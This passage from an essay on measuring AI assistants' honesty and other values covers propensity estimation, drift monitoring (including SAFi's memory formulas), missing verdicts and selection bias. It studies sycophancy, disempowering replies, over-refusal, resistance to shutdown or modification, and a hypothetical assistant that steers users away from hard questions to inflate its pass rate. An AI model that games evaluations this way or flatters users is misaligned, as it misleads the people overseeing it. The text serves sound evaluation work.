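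To estimate a system's θ, the team gives it several hundred items and finds the value of θ that makes its results most probable. For each candidate value, a success adds log P to a total and a failure adds log(1 − P), and the candidate with the highest total is the estimate. To check the method, the team instructed 12 language models to lean toward one extreme or the other to varying degrees. Across four tendencies, the correlation between the instructed and estimated levels was 0.9 or higher in 37 of 48 cases. At the extremes, the method may show that a system is far to one side but not how far. When the team instructed OpenAI's o1 to be as reluctant as possible to speak beyond its knowledge, the estimate was −13.7 with a standard error of 393, on a scale that runs from −3 to +3.

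If the tendency makes no difference to an item, the item's interval is unlimited, with l at minus infinity and u at plus infinity. As the interval widens, w grows without limit, e^(1/w) approaches 1, s approaches c, and A approaches 1. Both σ factors also approach 1, so P is 1 for any finite θ. A success adds log 1, or zero, to the log-likelihood of every candidate θ. The likelihood is therefore flat, and a thousand such successes would neither move the estimate nor make it more certain. A failure on such an item would be impossible under the model, so something other than the tendency must have caused it, perhaps a lack of skill.

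This works only if the interval is unlimited. GPT-4.1's rating scale ends at −3 and +3, and the probability of success on an irrelevant item with the interval [−3, +3] still varies slightly with θ. With c = 1, it is 1 at θ = 0 and 0.967 at θ = 1. After 100 successes, θ = 1 is about 27 times less likely relative to θ = 0 than it was before. Irrelevant items would slowly build up false evidence of neutrality, just as a midpoint default does. It is safer to leave such items out or give them infinite limits, as some of the examples do in the rating scales of *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026).

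Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether tendencies help predict behavior on new tasks. They trained a classifier to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using ratings of 18 skills and kinds of knowledge that the question required. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text provided, adding the intervals for the tendencies typically improved prediction by 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

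A harder test used six existing benchmarks not designed around these tendencies. Adding tendencies made no significant difference when the classifier had trained on questions from all six. On a benchmark it had never seen, adding them improved prediction by 0.019 on average, with gains for 10 of the 12 models. Tendencies therefore carry over somewhat to unfamiliar tasks, though the gain is small. The classifier used the questions' intervals rather than each model's estimated θ, so this is only indirect evidence that a θ measured on one set of tasks predicts behavior on another.

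### From one kind of occasion to another

A single θ for honesty would assume that admitting a file is missing and giving frank feedback on a poem draw on the same tendency. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether human traits work this way. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that measures of a trait are poor predictors of what a person does in a particular situation, with correlations seldom above about 0.3. Someone who never cheats at cards, for example, may still pad an expense claim. In 2001, William Fleeson offered a way to reconcile this with the existence of traits. A person's behavior varies widely from hour to hour, but its average over many hours is stable.

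Both can be right because averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each situation. If conduct in any two single situations correlates at ρ, the averages over two separate sets of n situations correlate at

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If honesty in any two situations correlates at ρ = 0.2, the averages over two sets of 20 situations correlate at 0.83. A broad honesty score can therefore predict another broad honesty score well but still be a poor guide to what the assistant will do when a particular user asks about a particular poem.

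Anyone who estimates a pass rate for each kind of occasion has to decide how much the kinds should inform one another. Keeping them separate leaves the rare kinds with almost no evidence. Merging them assumes that they are all alike. Partial pooling is a compromise in which each kind starts from the rate typical of the others and moves away from it as its own verdicts accumulate:

estimate = (passes + km) / (occasions + k).

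Here m is the typical pass rate across kinds, and k is the number of verdicts that the typical rate is worth. If the kinds have had similar pass rates in the past, k should be large. If their rates have been scattered, it should be small. This is the Beta calculation again, with the other kinds of occasion supplying the prior. Suppose that earlier months suggest m = 90% and k = 10:

| Kind of honesty occasion | Occasions | Passes | Own pass rate | Partially pooled | 95% interval |
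|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A needed file is missing | 60 | 57 | 95% | 94% | 88% to 98% |
| User asks whether it is an AI | 30 | 27 | 90% | 90% | 79% to 97% |
| Assistant notices its own mistake | 2 | 1 | 50% | 83% | 59% to 98% |
| User asks for feedback on a poem | 0 | 0 | None | 90% | 66% to 99.7% |

The estimate for missing files barely changes, because it already rests on 60 cases. The one failure in two cases of noticing a mistake no longer looks like a collapse, but it still lowers the estimate. The 90% for feedback on poems comes entirely from the other kinds of cases, so that row should stay marked as untested and show its wide interval.

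Borrowing an estimate from one kind of situation for another is easiest to defend when both put the assistant under similar pressure. Admitting that a spreadsheet didn't open and admitting that a web page didn't load are probably close enough. Telling a proud author that a poem is weak is different, because the assistant could avoid disappointing the user by flattering them. Passing tests with neutral questions is also weak evidence of honesty under pressure, as the lies in the MASK benchmark show. Topics can matter just as much. For example, estimating Claude's sycophancy in spirituality conversations from its other guidance conversations would have missed most of it.

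A monitor can check whether borrowing works by hiding the verdicts for one well-tested kind of occasion, predicting its pass rate from the other kinds, and comparing the prediction with the real rate. If the monitor repeats this for each well-tested kind and the predictions miss by 20 points, an estimate for an untested kind could easily be off by as much, so k should be small enough for the interval to allow for an error of that size.

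## Following a value over time

Any estimate of an assistant's honesty goes out of date, because companies change their models and users change what they ask. Monitors therefore keep a running record and watch it for drift, a change over time in how the system acts in the same kind of situation. The record needs a rule for values that the latest conversation didn't test. A poor rule can make an assistant seem to drift when only its users' requests have changed.

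### How SAFi keeps a memory

SAFi (the Self-Alignment Framework Interface) is an open-source program by Nelson Amaya, an IT director, that sits between users and a language model. It is a good worked example because its formulas are short and public. One module drafts a reply and another approves or blocks it. A third, the Conscience, is a language model that scores the reply on each of the assistant's values. The fourth, the Spirit, uses only arithmetic to turn these scores into a long-term memory and a measure of drift. SAFi then adds a short coaching note to the model's next prompt.

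In the framework's paper, *SAFi*, each score is −1, 0 or 1. *AI Alignment is a Systems Architecture Problem, Not a Prompt Problem* (Amaya, 2026) later describes a continuous scale from −1 for a violation to 1 for perfect alignment, with 0 labeled "Neutral / Not Applicable". A reply that handled a test of prudence neither well nor badly therefore gets the same score as one that had nothing to do with prudence.

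The memory is an exponential moving average, which gives recent scores more weight than old ones:

new memory = β × old memory + (1 − β) × latest score.

The decay β is 0.9 by default. Amaya published the code for this step in February 2026 in *I Built a Feedback Loop That Coaches LLMs at Runtime Using NumPy*. The code applies the formula on every turn, including to values scored 0. SAFi is still under development, so the following numbers may not apply to the current version of `spirit.py`, the file with these formulas.

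### What untested turns do to the memory

Suppose, ignoring the weights, that an assistant has a perfect memory of 1 for honesty. A violation, scored −1, lowers it to 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.80. Three untested turns, each scored 0, instead lower it from 1 to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.73. Three recipe requests that don't test honesty therefore lower the memory more than one lie does.

Untested turns also make a bad record look better. If the assistant has failed every honesty test and its memory stands at −1, three recipe requests raise it to −0.73. Untested turns move both good and bad records toward 0, because scoring a blank as 0 gives it the midpoint of the scale by default.

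In the long run, the memory for a value settles near the share of turns in which the value comes up, multiplied by the assistant's average score on those turns. If justice comes up in one turn out of five and the assistant always upholds it, the memory for justice will stay around 0.2. It would also stay around 0.2 if justice came up every turn and the assistant failed 40% of the time.

This could affect SAFi's instructions to the model. The coaching note names the assistant's weakest value, and Amaya's example describes a score of 0.21 for justice as "very low". The post doesn't explain how SAFi calculated 0.21, but if it comes from the memory, the note may direct the model to improve on a value that scored low only because it rarely came up.

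### What untested values do to the drift figure

SAFi's drift figure compares the latest turn with the memory. Each is a list with one number per value, which is the value's score multiplied by its weight. Drift is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so it runs from 0 if they point the same way, through 1 if they are at right angles, to 2 if they point in opposite directions.

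One of SAFi's example assistants is a financial educator with four values: the client's best interest (weight 0.4), prudence, transparency and objectivity (0.2 each). After a long history of passing on everything, its memory points in the direction (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), which has length 0.529. Suppose that the next question calls only for prudence, and the assistant is prudent. The turn is (0, 0.2, 0, 0), so

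cosine = (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.529) = 0.38,

and drift is 0.62. Other turns give these figures:

| What happens in the turn | Drift |
|---|---|
| All four values come up, and the assistant passes on all | 0 |
| Only the client's interest comes up, and the assistant passes | 0.24 |
| The assistant fails on prudence and passes on the rest | 0.29 |
| Only prudence comes up, and the assistant passes | 0.62 |
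| The assistant fails on the client's interest and passes on the rest | 1.14 |
| No value comes up | Undefined |

A prudent answer to a narrow question thus produces twice as much drift as an imprudent answer to a broad one. In the last row, the turn has length zero, so the formula would divide by zero. Amaya's code correctly returns no drift figure in that case, but the memory still shrinks.

SAFi also gives each turn an overall score from 1 to 10, with a similar result. If the scaling is linear and the judge is fully confident, the turn that passes only prudence gets 6.4, while the turn that fails prudence but passes the rest gets 8.2.

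Even without blanks, the drift figure can miss a slow decline, although Amaya's description of SAFi in *The Five Faculties* says the figure helps operators detect gradual erosion of alignment. The memory follows the assistant's behavior, so the gap between them stays small when behavior changes slowly. Suppose the score for prudence falls from 1 to −1 over 100 turns, by 0.02 each turn, while the other scores stay at 1. Drift never rises above 0.004, although the assistant ends up violating the value completely. To catch a slow change, a monitor needs a fixed baseline, such as the first month after release.

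SAFi's published benchmarks don't show whether its memory works. The framework handled 197 of 200 prompts correctly, compared with 176 for the same model with only written instructions. But a prompt counted as a pass if SAFi correctly approved or blocked a draft, so the benchmarks test the gate, not the memory or the drift figure.

### Three ways to handle the gaps

The simplest fix is to update a value's memory only when a verdict arrives. Three recipe requests then leave a memory of 1 unchanged, while a violation still lowers it to 0.80. This works well for values that come up every day, because their memory is never very old.

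For rarely tested values, skipping hides how old the evidence is. With β at 0.9, the ten latest verdicts carry about 65% of the weight, whether they span an hour or two years. Skipping also doesn't fix the cosine measure of drift. If SAFi compared only the values that came up in a turn, a turn with a single test could only show a drift of 0 or 2. It is better to follow each value separately.

The second repair keeps the estimate where it is during a gap but widens the interval around it. With pass-or-fail verdicts, this takes one extra step in the Beta updating described earlier: each month, the monitor multiplies both counts by a number slightly below 1 before adding new verdicts. In the second month of the honesty example, 36 passes and 4 failures gave Beta(37, 5). If the evidence loses half its weight every six months, which means multiplying by about 0.89 a month, a long silence looks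 like this:

| Time without an honesty occasion | Distribution | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(37, 5) | 88% | 77% to 96% |
| 6 months | Beta(18.5, 2.5) | 88% | 72% to 98% |
| 12 months | Beta(9.25, 1.25) | 88% | 64% to 99% |

When no new verdicts arrive, the two counts fade but the mean stays the same. The next verdicts then have more effect on the mean, because they are added to smaller counts. A monitor can choose the rate of fading by checking which rate would have best predicted past months, and should cut the counts sharply when a new version comes out. Once the two counts add up to less than 2, the original prior describes current knowledge better than they do.

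For scores on a continuous scale, engineers often use a Kalman filter, which alternates between two steps. The prediction step keeps the estimate but adds to its variance, to allow for changes since the last measurement. The update step moves the estimate toward a new measurement by the fraction

P / (P + R),

where P is the variance of the estimate and R is the variance of the measurement. If there is no measurement, the filter runs only the prediction step.

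Suppose an assistant's honesty rating is 90 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and its true level typically moves up or down by 3 points a month. After three months without a test, the estimate is still 90, but the standard deviation has grown to √(25 + 3 × 9) = 7.2. If new ratings then average 70, also with a standard deviation of 7.2, the filter moves the estimate halfway, to 80. Without the gap, it would have moved the estimate only to about 83.5. For pass rates near 100%, discounted Beta counts are safer, because the filter's symmetrical intervals can extend above 100%.

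The third repair is to show when the value was last tested, as in "harmlessness: 5 of 5, last tested seven months ago, two versions back". This requires no assumption about how quickly assistants change, so it suits public reports and values that come up only a few times a year. It also works well alongside either of the other repairs. However, readers must decide for themselves how much to discount old evidence.

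The entry should give the date as well as the version, because services can change without a new version name. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to rate the same 55 policies twice a day for 30 days. Three changes in the services shifted the ratings but left little or no trace in the interface. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later knowledge cutoff than usual on six days, and its ratings changed on exactly those days.

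### Splitting a change into occasions and behavior

Sometimes the only figure with a long history is a raw rate, such as failures per conversation. If a monitor also knows the occasion rate at both ends of the period, the change in the raw rate splits exactly into two parts. Let q be the occasion rate and f the failure rate on occasions, so that failures per conversation are qf. Then

change from occasions = (q₂ − q₁) × (f₁ + f₂) / 2

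change from behavior = (f₂ − f₁) × (q₁ + q₂) / 2.

Here is the honesty example, in failures per 1,000 conversations:

| | Total change | From occasions | From behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 to month 2 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Month 2 to month 3 | +8 | 0 | +8 |
| Month 1 to month 3, directly | +2 | −12 | +14 |

The last row compares only the first and third months, and shows how nearly the two changes cancel out.

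The first two rows add up to −6 and +8. These also total +2, but the split differs from the direct comparison because the effect of one change depends on whether the other has already happened. A higher failure rate has a larger effect when there are more occasions. The direct comparison averages over the two possible orders, while the monthly rows follow the actual order, so a monitor with monthly data should add up the monthly rows.

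The part that the formula assigns to behavior can still include the effect of a change in requests. Suppose the assistant fails in 5% of cases where a file is missing and in 35% of cases where a user wants frank feedback on a poem, and neither rate changes. A month with 33 missing files and 7 poems would produce about 4 failures, and a month with 7 missing files and 33 poems would produce about 12. These are the totals in months 2 and 3 of the example, but here they occur without any drift. A monitor should therefore apply the split to each kind of occasion separately where there are enough cases.

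### Why the disempowerment trend has no known cause

The disempowerment study by Sharma and colleagues has the same difficulty on a much larger scale. The AI judge rated its 1.5 million conversations as follows:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| The user's value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
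| The user's actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

All of these are rates per conversation, so they depend on what people use Claude for as well as on how Claude acts.

The upward trend that Sharma and colleagues found in user-rated conversations was clearest after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, but the team warns against attributing the rise to any model.

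Anthropic's summary of the study lists several other explanations. The mix of users may have changed, or people may have become more comfortable bringing personal problems to an AI. Either would raise the occasion rate. The people who rate conversations, or the kind of conversation they choose to rate, may also have changed.

Another possibility is that better models attract fewer complaints about ordinary mistakes, so disempowering conversations make up a larger share of those that users rate. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 20 are disempowering and 400 are complaints about mistakes. If half of the complaints disappear, the disempowering share rises from 2% to 2.5%, even though the number of disempowering conversations is still 20.

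Disempowerment potential varies enough by topic that a modest shift in what people use Claude for can change the overall rate. The judge found it in about 9.5% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in almost none about software. If relationship and lifestyle conversations grew from 4% to 8% of the total and software conversations shrank by the same amount, the overall rate would rise by almost 0.4 percentage points, even if Claude acted exactly as before within each topic.

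Anthropic also says that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models, and that sycophantic agreement is the most common way Claude distorts beliefs. This makes a change in occasions somewhat more plausible, but other kinds of behavior, such as writing a user's personal messages word for word, could still have gotten worse.

Telling these explanations apart would require counting the occasions in each quarter. The two-pass judge described earlier could first pick out the messages that ask for guidance on a personal matter, then rate only the replies to those. If the rate of distortion in these replies stayed flat while the number of occasions grew, the rise would come from the growing number of requests. This wouldn't remove the bias in who rates conversations, but it would show whether the assistant's conduct changed within the rated sample. A company that deletes conversations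 after a while can prepare for such questions by saving monthly counts of occasions and verdicts for each topic.

### An instrument for detecting drift

Asking every version the same questions avoids the problem of changing requests. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) also measures how much the results vary when the model stays the same, which most such comparisons don't do.

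Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether a model would turn down resources or access that its task doesn't need. Another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified by its operator. Each question has six wordings. A third set has 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark. A separate model classifies each reply as aligned or not, and drift is the difference between two versions in the percentage of aligned replies. Every question tests a value, so untested turns can't dilute the result.

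In the null test, each model answers everything twice. Since both sets of answers come from the same model, the true difference is zero and any measured difference is noise. Kaplan did this for 40 combinations of model and settings. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

The smallest detectable drift is the smallest change that the instrument would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with reasoning on. It was 6.5 to 11 points for the same model with reasoning off and for Llama 3.1 8B, because their answers varied more. For the shorter set of harmful requests, the smallest detectable drift was 11 to 23 points. Most of the noise came from the tested models rather than the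 judge, so adding questions would help more than using a better judge. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

To check that the instrument notices real drift, Kaplan trained copies of the models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The comparison was always with a copy trained only on correct answers. These are the changes in self-interest for Qwen, in percentage points:

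| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The copy trained on 75% harmful answers seemed unchanged with reasoning on, and Kaplan could rule out a drift of more than about 3 points, but it had changed enormously with reasoning off. A test result therefore applies only to the settings used, and anyone monitoring the model has to keep those settings the same from month to month or record when they change.

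A single overall score can also hide changes in individual dimensions. In an early trial covering seven dimensions of alignment, two clearly changed but the overall score didn't. Kaplan wrote new questions for those two before measuring them again, which was wise, because a dimension chosen for its large change will usually show a smaller one the second time. On self-interest, the drop shrank from about 18 points to 12.

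The instrument also produces gaps, because Qwen sometimes used up its text allowance while reasoning and never gave an answer. Kaplan discarded those attempts and asked again, but a later experiment suggested that the longest deliberations showed more drift, so discarding them probably hid some of it. The study also covers only two small models, with drift that Kaplan induced deliberately, and its questions look like tests. The study is good evidence that the method can detect a change of known size, but weaker evidence about how much drift to expect in a commercial assistant.

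A monitor who has only ordinary conversations can run a version of the null test by drawing two random samples from the same month and comparing their pass rates. A monitor who uses fixed questions should let everything that normally varies change between repeats. In Vasilyev's study, answers from consecutive days differed more than two answers from the same day, most likely because the order of the questions changed daily. Repeating the questions only within a single day, in the same order, would have made the chatbots look more consistent than they were.

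### Could the fall from 36 to 28 be chance?

In the honesty example, the assistant passed on 36 of 40 occasions in the second month and 28 of 40 in the third. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a gap like this would appear if its conduct hadn't changed. The two months had 16 failures in 80 occasions. If the month made no difference, every set of 16 occasions would be equally likely to be the failures. The chance that 12 or more of them would fall in the third month is 2.4%, and the chance of a gap at least this large in either direction is 4.8%.

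This is just below the usual 5% threshold, so the decline is probably real, but the evidence is thin. A rough 95% interval for the size of the decline runs from 3 to 37 percentage points. The threshold is also too lenient for someone who makes many comparisons. A monitor who checks three values every month makes 36 comparisons a year and can expect up to two false alarms at this level, even if nothing changes.

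A longer baseline makes the case for a decline much stronger. The assistant passed on 126 of 140 occasions in the first two months, compared with 28 of 40 later. If the pass rate had not changed, the chance of a gap this large would be about 0.4%. A monitor should choose the length of the baseline in advance, since it is easy to find one that makes a decline look significant. Pooling the first two months also assumes that their honesty occasions were similar in kind, which is uncertain here because the occasion rate fell from 10% to 4% between them.

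The test checks only whether chance could explain the difference between the two months, and it assumes the occasions are independent. It can't distinguish worse conduct from a shift toward harder requests, such as the move from missing files to poems. Before reporting drift, a monitor should score both months with the same judge and instructions, then read the 12 failures to see what kinds of occasion they came from.

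Forty honesty occasions a month are too few to detect anything but a large change. With that many, a fall from 90% would have to be about 25 points to be caught 80% of the time, which is Kaplan's standard. Detecting a 5-point fall would take about 680 occasions in each month, or 17,000 conversations if 4% of them include an honesty occasion.

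## When the untested cases are not a random sample

A pass rate describes only the occasions that the judge scored. Readers usually apply it to the unscored occasions too, which is safe only if the scored occasions resemble them. Often they don't, sometimes because the assistant steers users away from questions it handles badly.

### Three kinds of missing data

In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that makes data go missing. Statisticians now distinguish three kinds of missing data, which *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates with a weighing scale.

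Data are missing completely at random if every case has the same chance of being missing, as when a weighing scale's batteries run out. If a monitor scores a random tenth of the month's conversations, the unscored ones are missing completely at random, so the pass rate is less precise than if every conversation were scored, but it is not biased.

Data are called "missing at random" if the chance of a gap is the same within groups that the analyst can identify, even if it differs between groups. A scale may fail more often on a soft surface, which does little harm if someone recorded the surface each time. A judge may also fail to return a verdict more often on long conversations. If failures among conversations of similar length are unrelated to how the assistant behaved, the monitor can give extra weight to the long conversations that did get a verdict.

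Data are missing not at random if, even after accounting for the recorded data, the chance of a gap depends on something unrecorded, such as the missing value itself. For example, a worn scale might fail to give a reading mostly when objects are heavy. A judge that refuses to read violent conversations creates the same problem, because the assistant may fail on harmlessness most often in those conversations. Suppose the judge records 36 passes and 4 fails but refuses to read another 20 conversations, half of which are fails. The published pass rate is 90%, but the true rate across all 60 conversations is about 77%.

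*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 AI judges on four tasks. One judge, a Claude Sonnet model, refused about 25% of requests to choose the more relevant of two passages about COVID-19 but none on the other three tasks, so its missing verdicts were not completely random. On another task, which showed 130 pairs of responses in both orders, the same judge stopped after 44 of the 260 comparisons because the team ran out of credit. That gap was unrelated to the judge's verdicts, so it would be harmless if the comparisons were in random order.

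The recorded verdicts can't show whether the others are missing at random, because that depends on what the missing verdicts would have been. But the conversations are usually still on file, so people can read a random sample of the unscored ones to find out.

### Why "not applicable" is a fourth case

In all three kinds, a true value exists but nobody recorded it. A recipe request, by contrast, has no honesty verdict to recover.

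Drug regulators make the same distinction. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), an international guideline, defines missing data as data that would have been meaningful but that nobody collected, as opposed to data that don't exist, such as a patient's quality of life after death. This distinction can be hard to apply, and in *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), statisticians ask for clearer guidance and mention a dispute about mishandled laboratory samples. Some treat a ruined sample as an event that removes the measurement, while others call it missing data because the patient did have a true result. The second view is more useful for AI monitoring, because the occasion still happened even if the judge crashed.

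| Gap in the record | Code | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor scored only a random sample | None | Missing completely at random |
| The judge breaks down on long conversations, and the log shows their length | Unscored | Missing at random, if length explains the breakdowns |
| The judge refuses to read violent conversations | Unscored | Probably missing not at random |
| The assistant's reply is too ambiguous to judge | Indeterminate | Probably missing not at random |
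| The user only wanted a recipe | Not applicable | No verdict exists |
| The assistant changed the subject before the user could ask | Not applicable | No verdict exists, and the assistant is the reason |

The last row resembles a death in a drug trial. The patient has no outcome to measure, but the treatment may have affected who died, so researchers can't simply leave out the dead and compare the survivors.

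### Selection by users

A shift in topics might explain the disempowerment trend, and Sharma and colleagues partly checked this. The six topics with the highest rates made up a growing share of user-rated conversations, but the rates also rose among conversations on those topics alone. The shift therefore can't explain the whole trend, although the mix of users within a topic may still have changed.

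Their data also show why complaints are a poor way to find failures. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, so a monitor who read only the thumbs-down conversations would find too few of these.

Sometimes the harm itself keeps evidence out of the data. Researchers looked for signs that users had acted against their own values on an assistant's advice, such as sending a message it wrote and later regretting it. They found such signs in 0.018% of conversations but consider this a lower bound, because many people who regret a message never return to the conversation to say so.

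An assistant's conduct can also affect who comes back. *RAW* (2026) proposes a way to measure how refusals change the chance that users return. Because language models answer with some randomness, nearly identical opening messages sometimes get a refusal and sometimes an answer, and the method compares how often those users return. It assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the refusal and the return, and that each kind of message could have received either response. If refusals drive away the people who ask difficult questions, next month's pass rate may rise even though the assistant's conduct hasn't improved.

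### Selection by the monitor

Monitors often score only the conversations that someone has flagged. Suppose an assistant passes on 900 of 1,000 occasions, and users flag half of the failures but only 1% of the passes. The scored sample then contains 50 failures and 9 passes, for a pass rate of 15% instead of 90%.

Screening can also make a sample unsuitable for other purposes. Sharma and colleagues screened out conversations in which the user shows malicious intent, because they don't think a model should empower such users. That makes sense for studying autonomy, but anyone who reused the remaining conversations to study harmlessness would miss many of the most important cases.

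Sometimes the filter removes the pattern an audit is looking for. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about people with mental health conditions who were described as either American or North Korean. Bias audits often discard refusals before scoring. Here that step removed 154, all from Llama 3.1. On questions about social situations, such as renting someone a room, Llama refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones. No scoring tool could detect this difference from the remaining replies.

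Putting the refusals back didn't solve the problem, because the tools that could tell biased replies from unbiased ones mostly treated a polite refusal as unbiased. The group that Llama refused more often therefore looked better treated. One AI judge had flagged replies about North Koreans 5.0 times as often as replies about Americans, but only 3.8 times as often once refusals were included. Kashif and colleagues recommend publishing each group's refusal rate next to its bias score. The size of the effect may be unusual, since only one of the three models refused anything.

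Small details of a filter can also change the result. In a second set of prompts, Llama refused North Koreans 1.76 times as often as Americans. A filter that recognized only straight apostrophes would have missed 20 refusals that spelled "can't" with a curly apostrophe, lowering the measured ratio to 1.15.

### Selection by the system

An assistant can become more or less willing to end a conversation, refuse a request or change the subject even when the questions stay the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing two questions about veterinary care partway through the study. Refusals also depended on the model's settings. With a fixed allowance for reasoning, it refused none of 480 attempts at these questions, but under two other configurations it refused between 471 and 479. A monitor who changed that setting between months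 could lose almost every verdict on a topic.

Quiet avoidance is harder to count than open refusal. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) uses the term "soft refusals" for conversational evasions that don't do what the prompt asks. Its keyword search for refusals produced no false alarms in a human check of 504 cases. But such a search can still miss many evasions, especially those without a phrase like "I can't".

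Whether an occasion is counted also depends on when the assistant diverts the conversation. If the user has already asked the difficult question, the trigger has occurred, and a judge who decides applicability without seeing the reply will still count the occasion. If the assistant diverts the conversation earlier, the user never asks the question, and the judge correctly enters "not applicable".

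### A version that avoids hard questions

Suppose two versions of an assistant each serve 100 similar users, and each user's opening message is likely to lead to a test of honesty. Half of the tests are easy, such as admitting that a file didn't open. The other half are hard, such as giving a frank opinion of a weak business plan. Version A lets all the tests happen. Version B behaves the same way as Version A when tested, but when users describe a business plan, it usually offers to format the document and suggests stopping there, so in 40 of the 50 hard cases the user never asks for an opinion.

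| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy occasions passed | 48 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Hard occasions passed | 30 of 50 | 6 of 10 |
| Hard occasions avoided | 0 | 40 |
| Total passed | 78 of 100 | 54 of 60 |
| Conditional pass rate | 78% | 90% |

Version B seems to be 12 points more honest than version A, but only because it avoids hard questions. Both versions pass 96% of the easy questions they answer and 60% of the hard ones.

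To notice this, the monitor has to classify each situation by the user's opening message, before either version has replied. Ding and Li (2017), in *Causal Inference*, explain that adjusting for something the treatment may have changed generally biases a comparison. This makes the conversation's length and final topic unsafe to use, since the replies may have changed them.

The 40 avoided cases have no verdicts, so any estimate that includes them concerns a hypothetical situation in which version B let the question come up. ICH accepts such estimates in drug trials but requires researchers to specify the hypothetical situation precisely. Here, the situation could be that the assistant has an instruction never to suggest ending a conversation.

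### Reweighting to a fixed mix

The simplest correction is to calculate a pass rate for each kind of situation and combine the rates in fixed proportions. With half easy and half hard, version B's rate is

0.5 × 96% + 0.5 × 60% = 78%,

the same as version A's. Another way to get this result is to weight each verdict by one divided by the chance that such a situation leads to a test. Version B faced 10 of 50 hard questions, a chance of 0.2, so each hard verdict counts five times:

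(48 + 5 × 6) / (50 + 5 × 10) = 78%.

Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. It requires the avoided questions to be like the hard questions version B did face, meaning they are missing at random within each level of difficulty.

That assumption is doubtful when the assistant chooses what to avoid. Suppose version B could still pass 30 of the 50 hard questions but allows only the 10 it handles best to be tested, and passes 9 of them. It would have passed only 21 of the other 40. Reweighting then gives 93%, which is 15 points too high.

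The method also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of situation must sometimes lead to a test. If version B avoided all 50 hard questions, there would be no verdicts to represent them. Even with 10 verdicts, changing one moves the reweighted rate by 5 percentage points. The 95% interval for 6 passes out of 10 runs from 26% to 88%, so the reweighted rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 92%. Ding and Li describe trimming, which drops cases with extreme weights, as a common remedy for unstable estimates. Here it would drop the hard questions, where the monitor most needs information.

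### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski proposed starting with no assumption about the missing cases. Version B's pass rate is 54% if it would have failed all 40 avoided questions, and 94% if it would have passed them all. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that the width of such a range equals the share of missing cases, here 40%. Random error in the 60 known verdicts adds to the uncertainty.

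Version A's 78% lies inside the range, so the verdicts alone can't show which version is more honest. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often too wide. The width is still useful to a monitor as a warning, because it grows with the number of questions avoided. A version that avoided 2 of the 100 questions would have a range only 2 points wide.

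The range narrows under the modest assumption that version B would have done no better on the avoided questions than on the hard ones it faced. It would then have passed at most 60% of the avoided questions, or 24. The upper bound falls to 78%, so version B is at best as honest as version A. This assumption is easier to defend than the one behind reweighting, which requires the two pass rates to be equal. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) quotes Manski's general principle that "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained."

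Filling gaps with a typical answer is a less cautious check. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, leaves refusals out of its analysis and counts them separately for each model and condition. It then repeats the analysis, filling each gap with the most common answer to that question. Applied to this example, the method would turn all 40 gaps into passes, because the most common verdict on hard questions is a pass, and give version B a 94% pass rate.

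### Comparing only situations that both versions face

Trials of treatments for deadly diseases have a similar problem. A good drug may keep very sick patients alive, which lowers the average quality of life among survivors and can make the drug look harmful. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) points out that comparing survivors in the two groups means comparing two different populations.

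Principal stratification, which Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced in 2002, divides patients by what would happen to them under each treatment. Some would survive either way, some only with the drug, some only without it, and some in neither case. Quality of life can be compared fairly only among those who would survive either way.

The corresponding group in the example is the 60 situations in which both versions would be tested. If version A also passes 60% of the 10 shared hard questions, both versions score 54 out of 60, and the apparent improvement disappears.

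The difficulty is that nobody can see who belongs to this group. Each patient receives one treatment, and each user talks to one version, so the monitor can't tell which of version A's hard conversations version B would have avoided. Randomly assigning users to versions makes the two groups similar but doesn't reveal this. The monitor can again calculate bounds:

- Version A failed 22 of its 100 occasions. If all 22 are among the 60 shared situations, it passed 38 of those, or 63%. If none are, it passed 100%.
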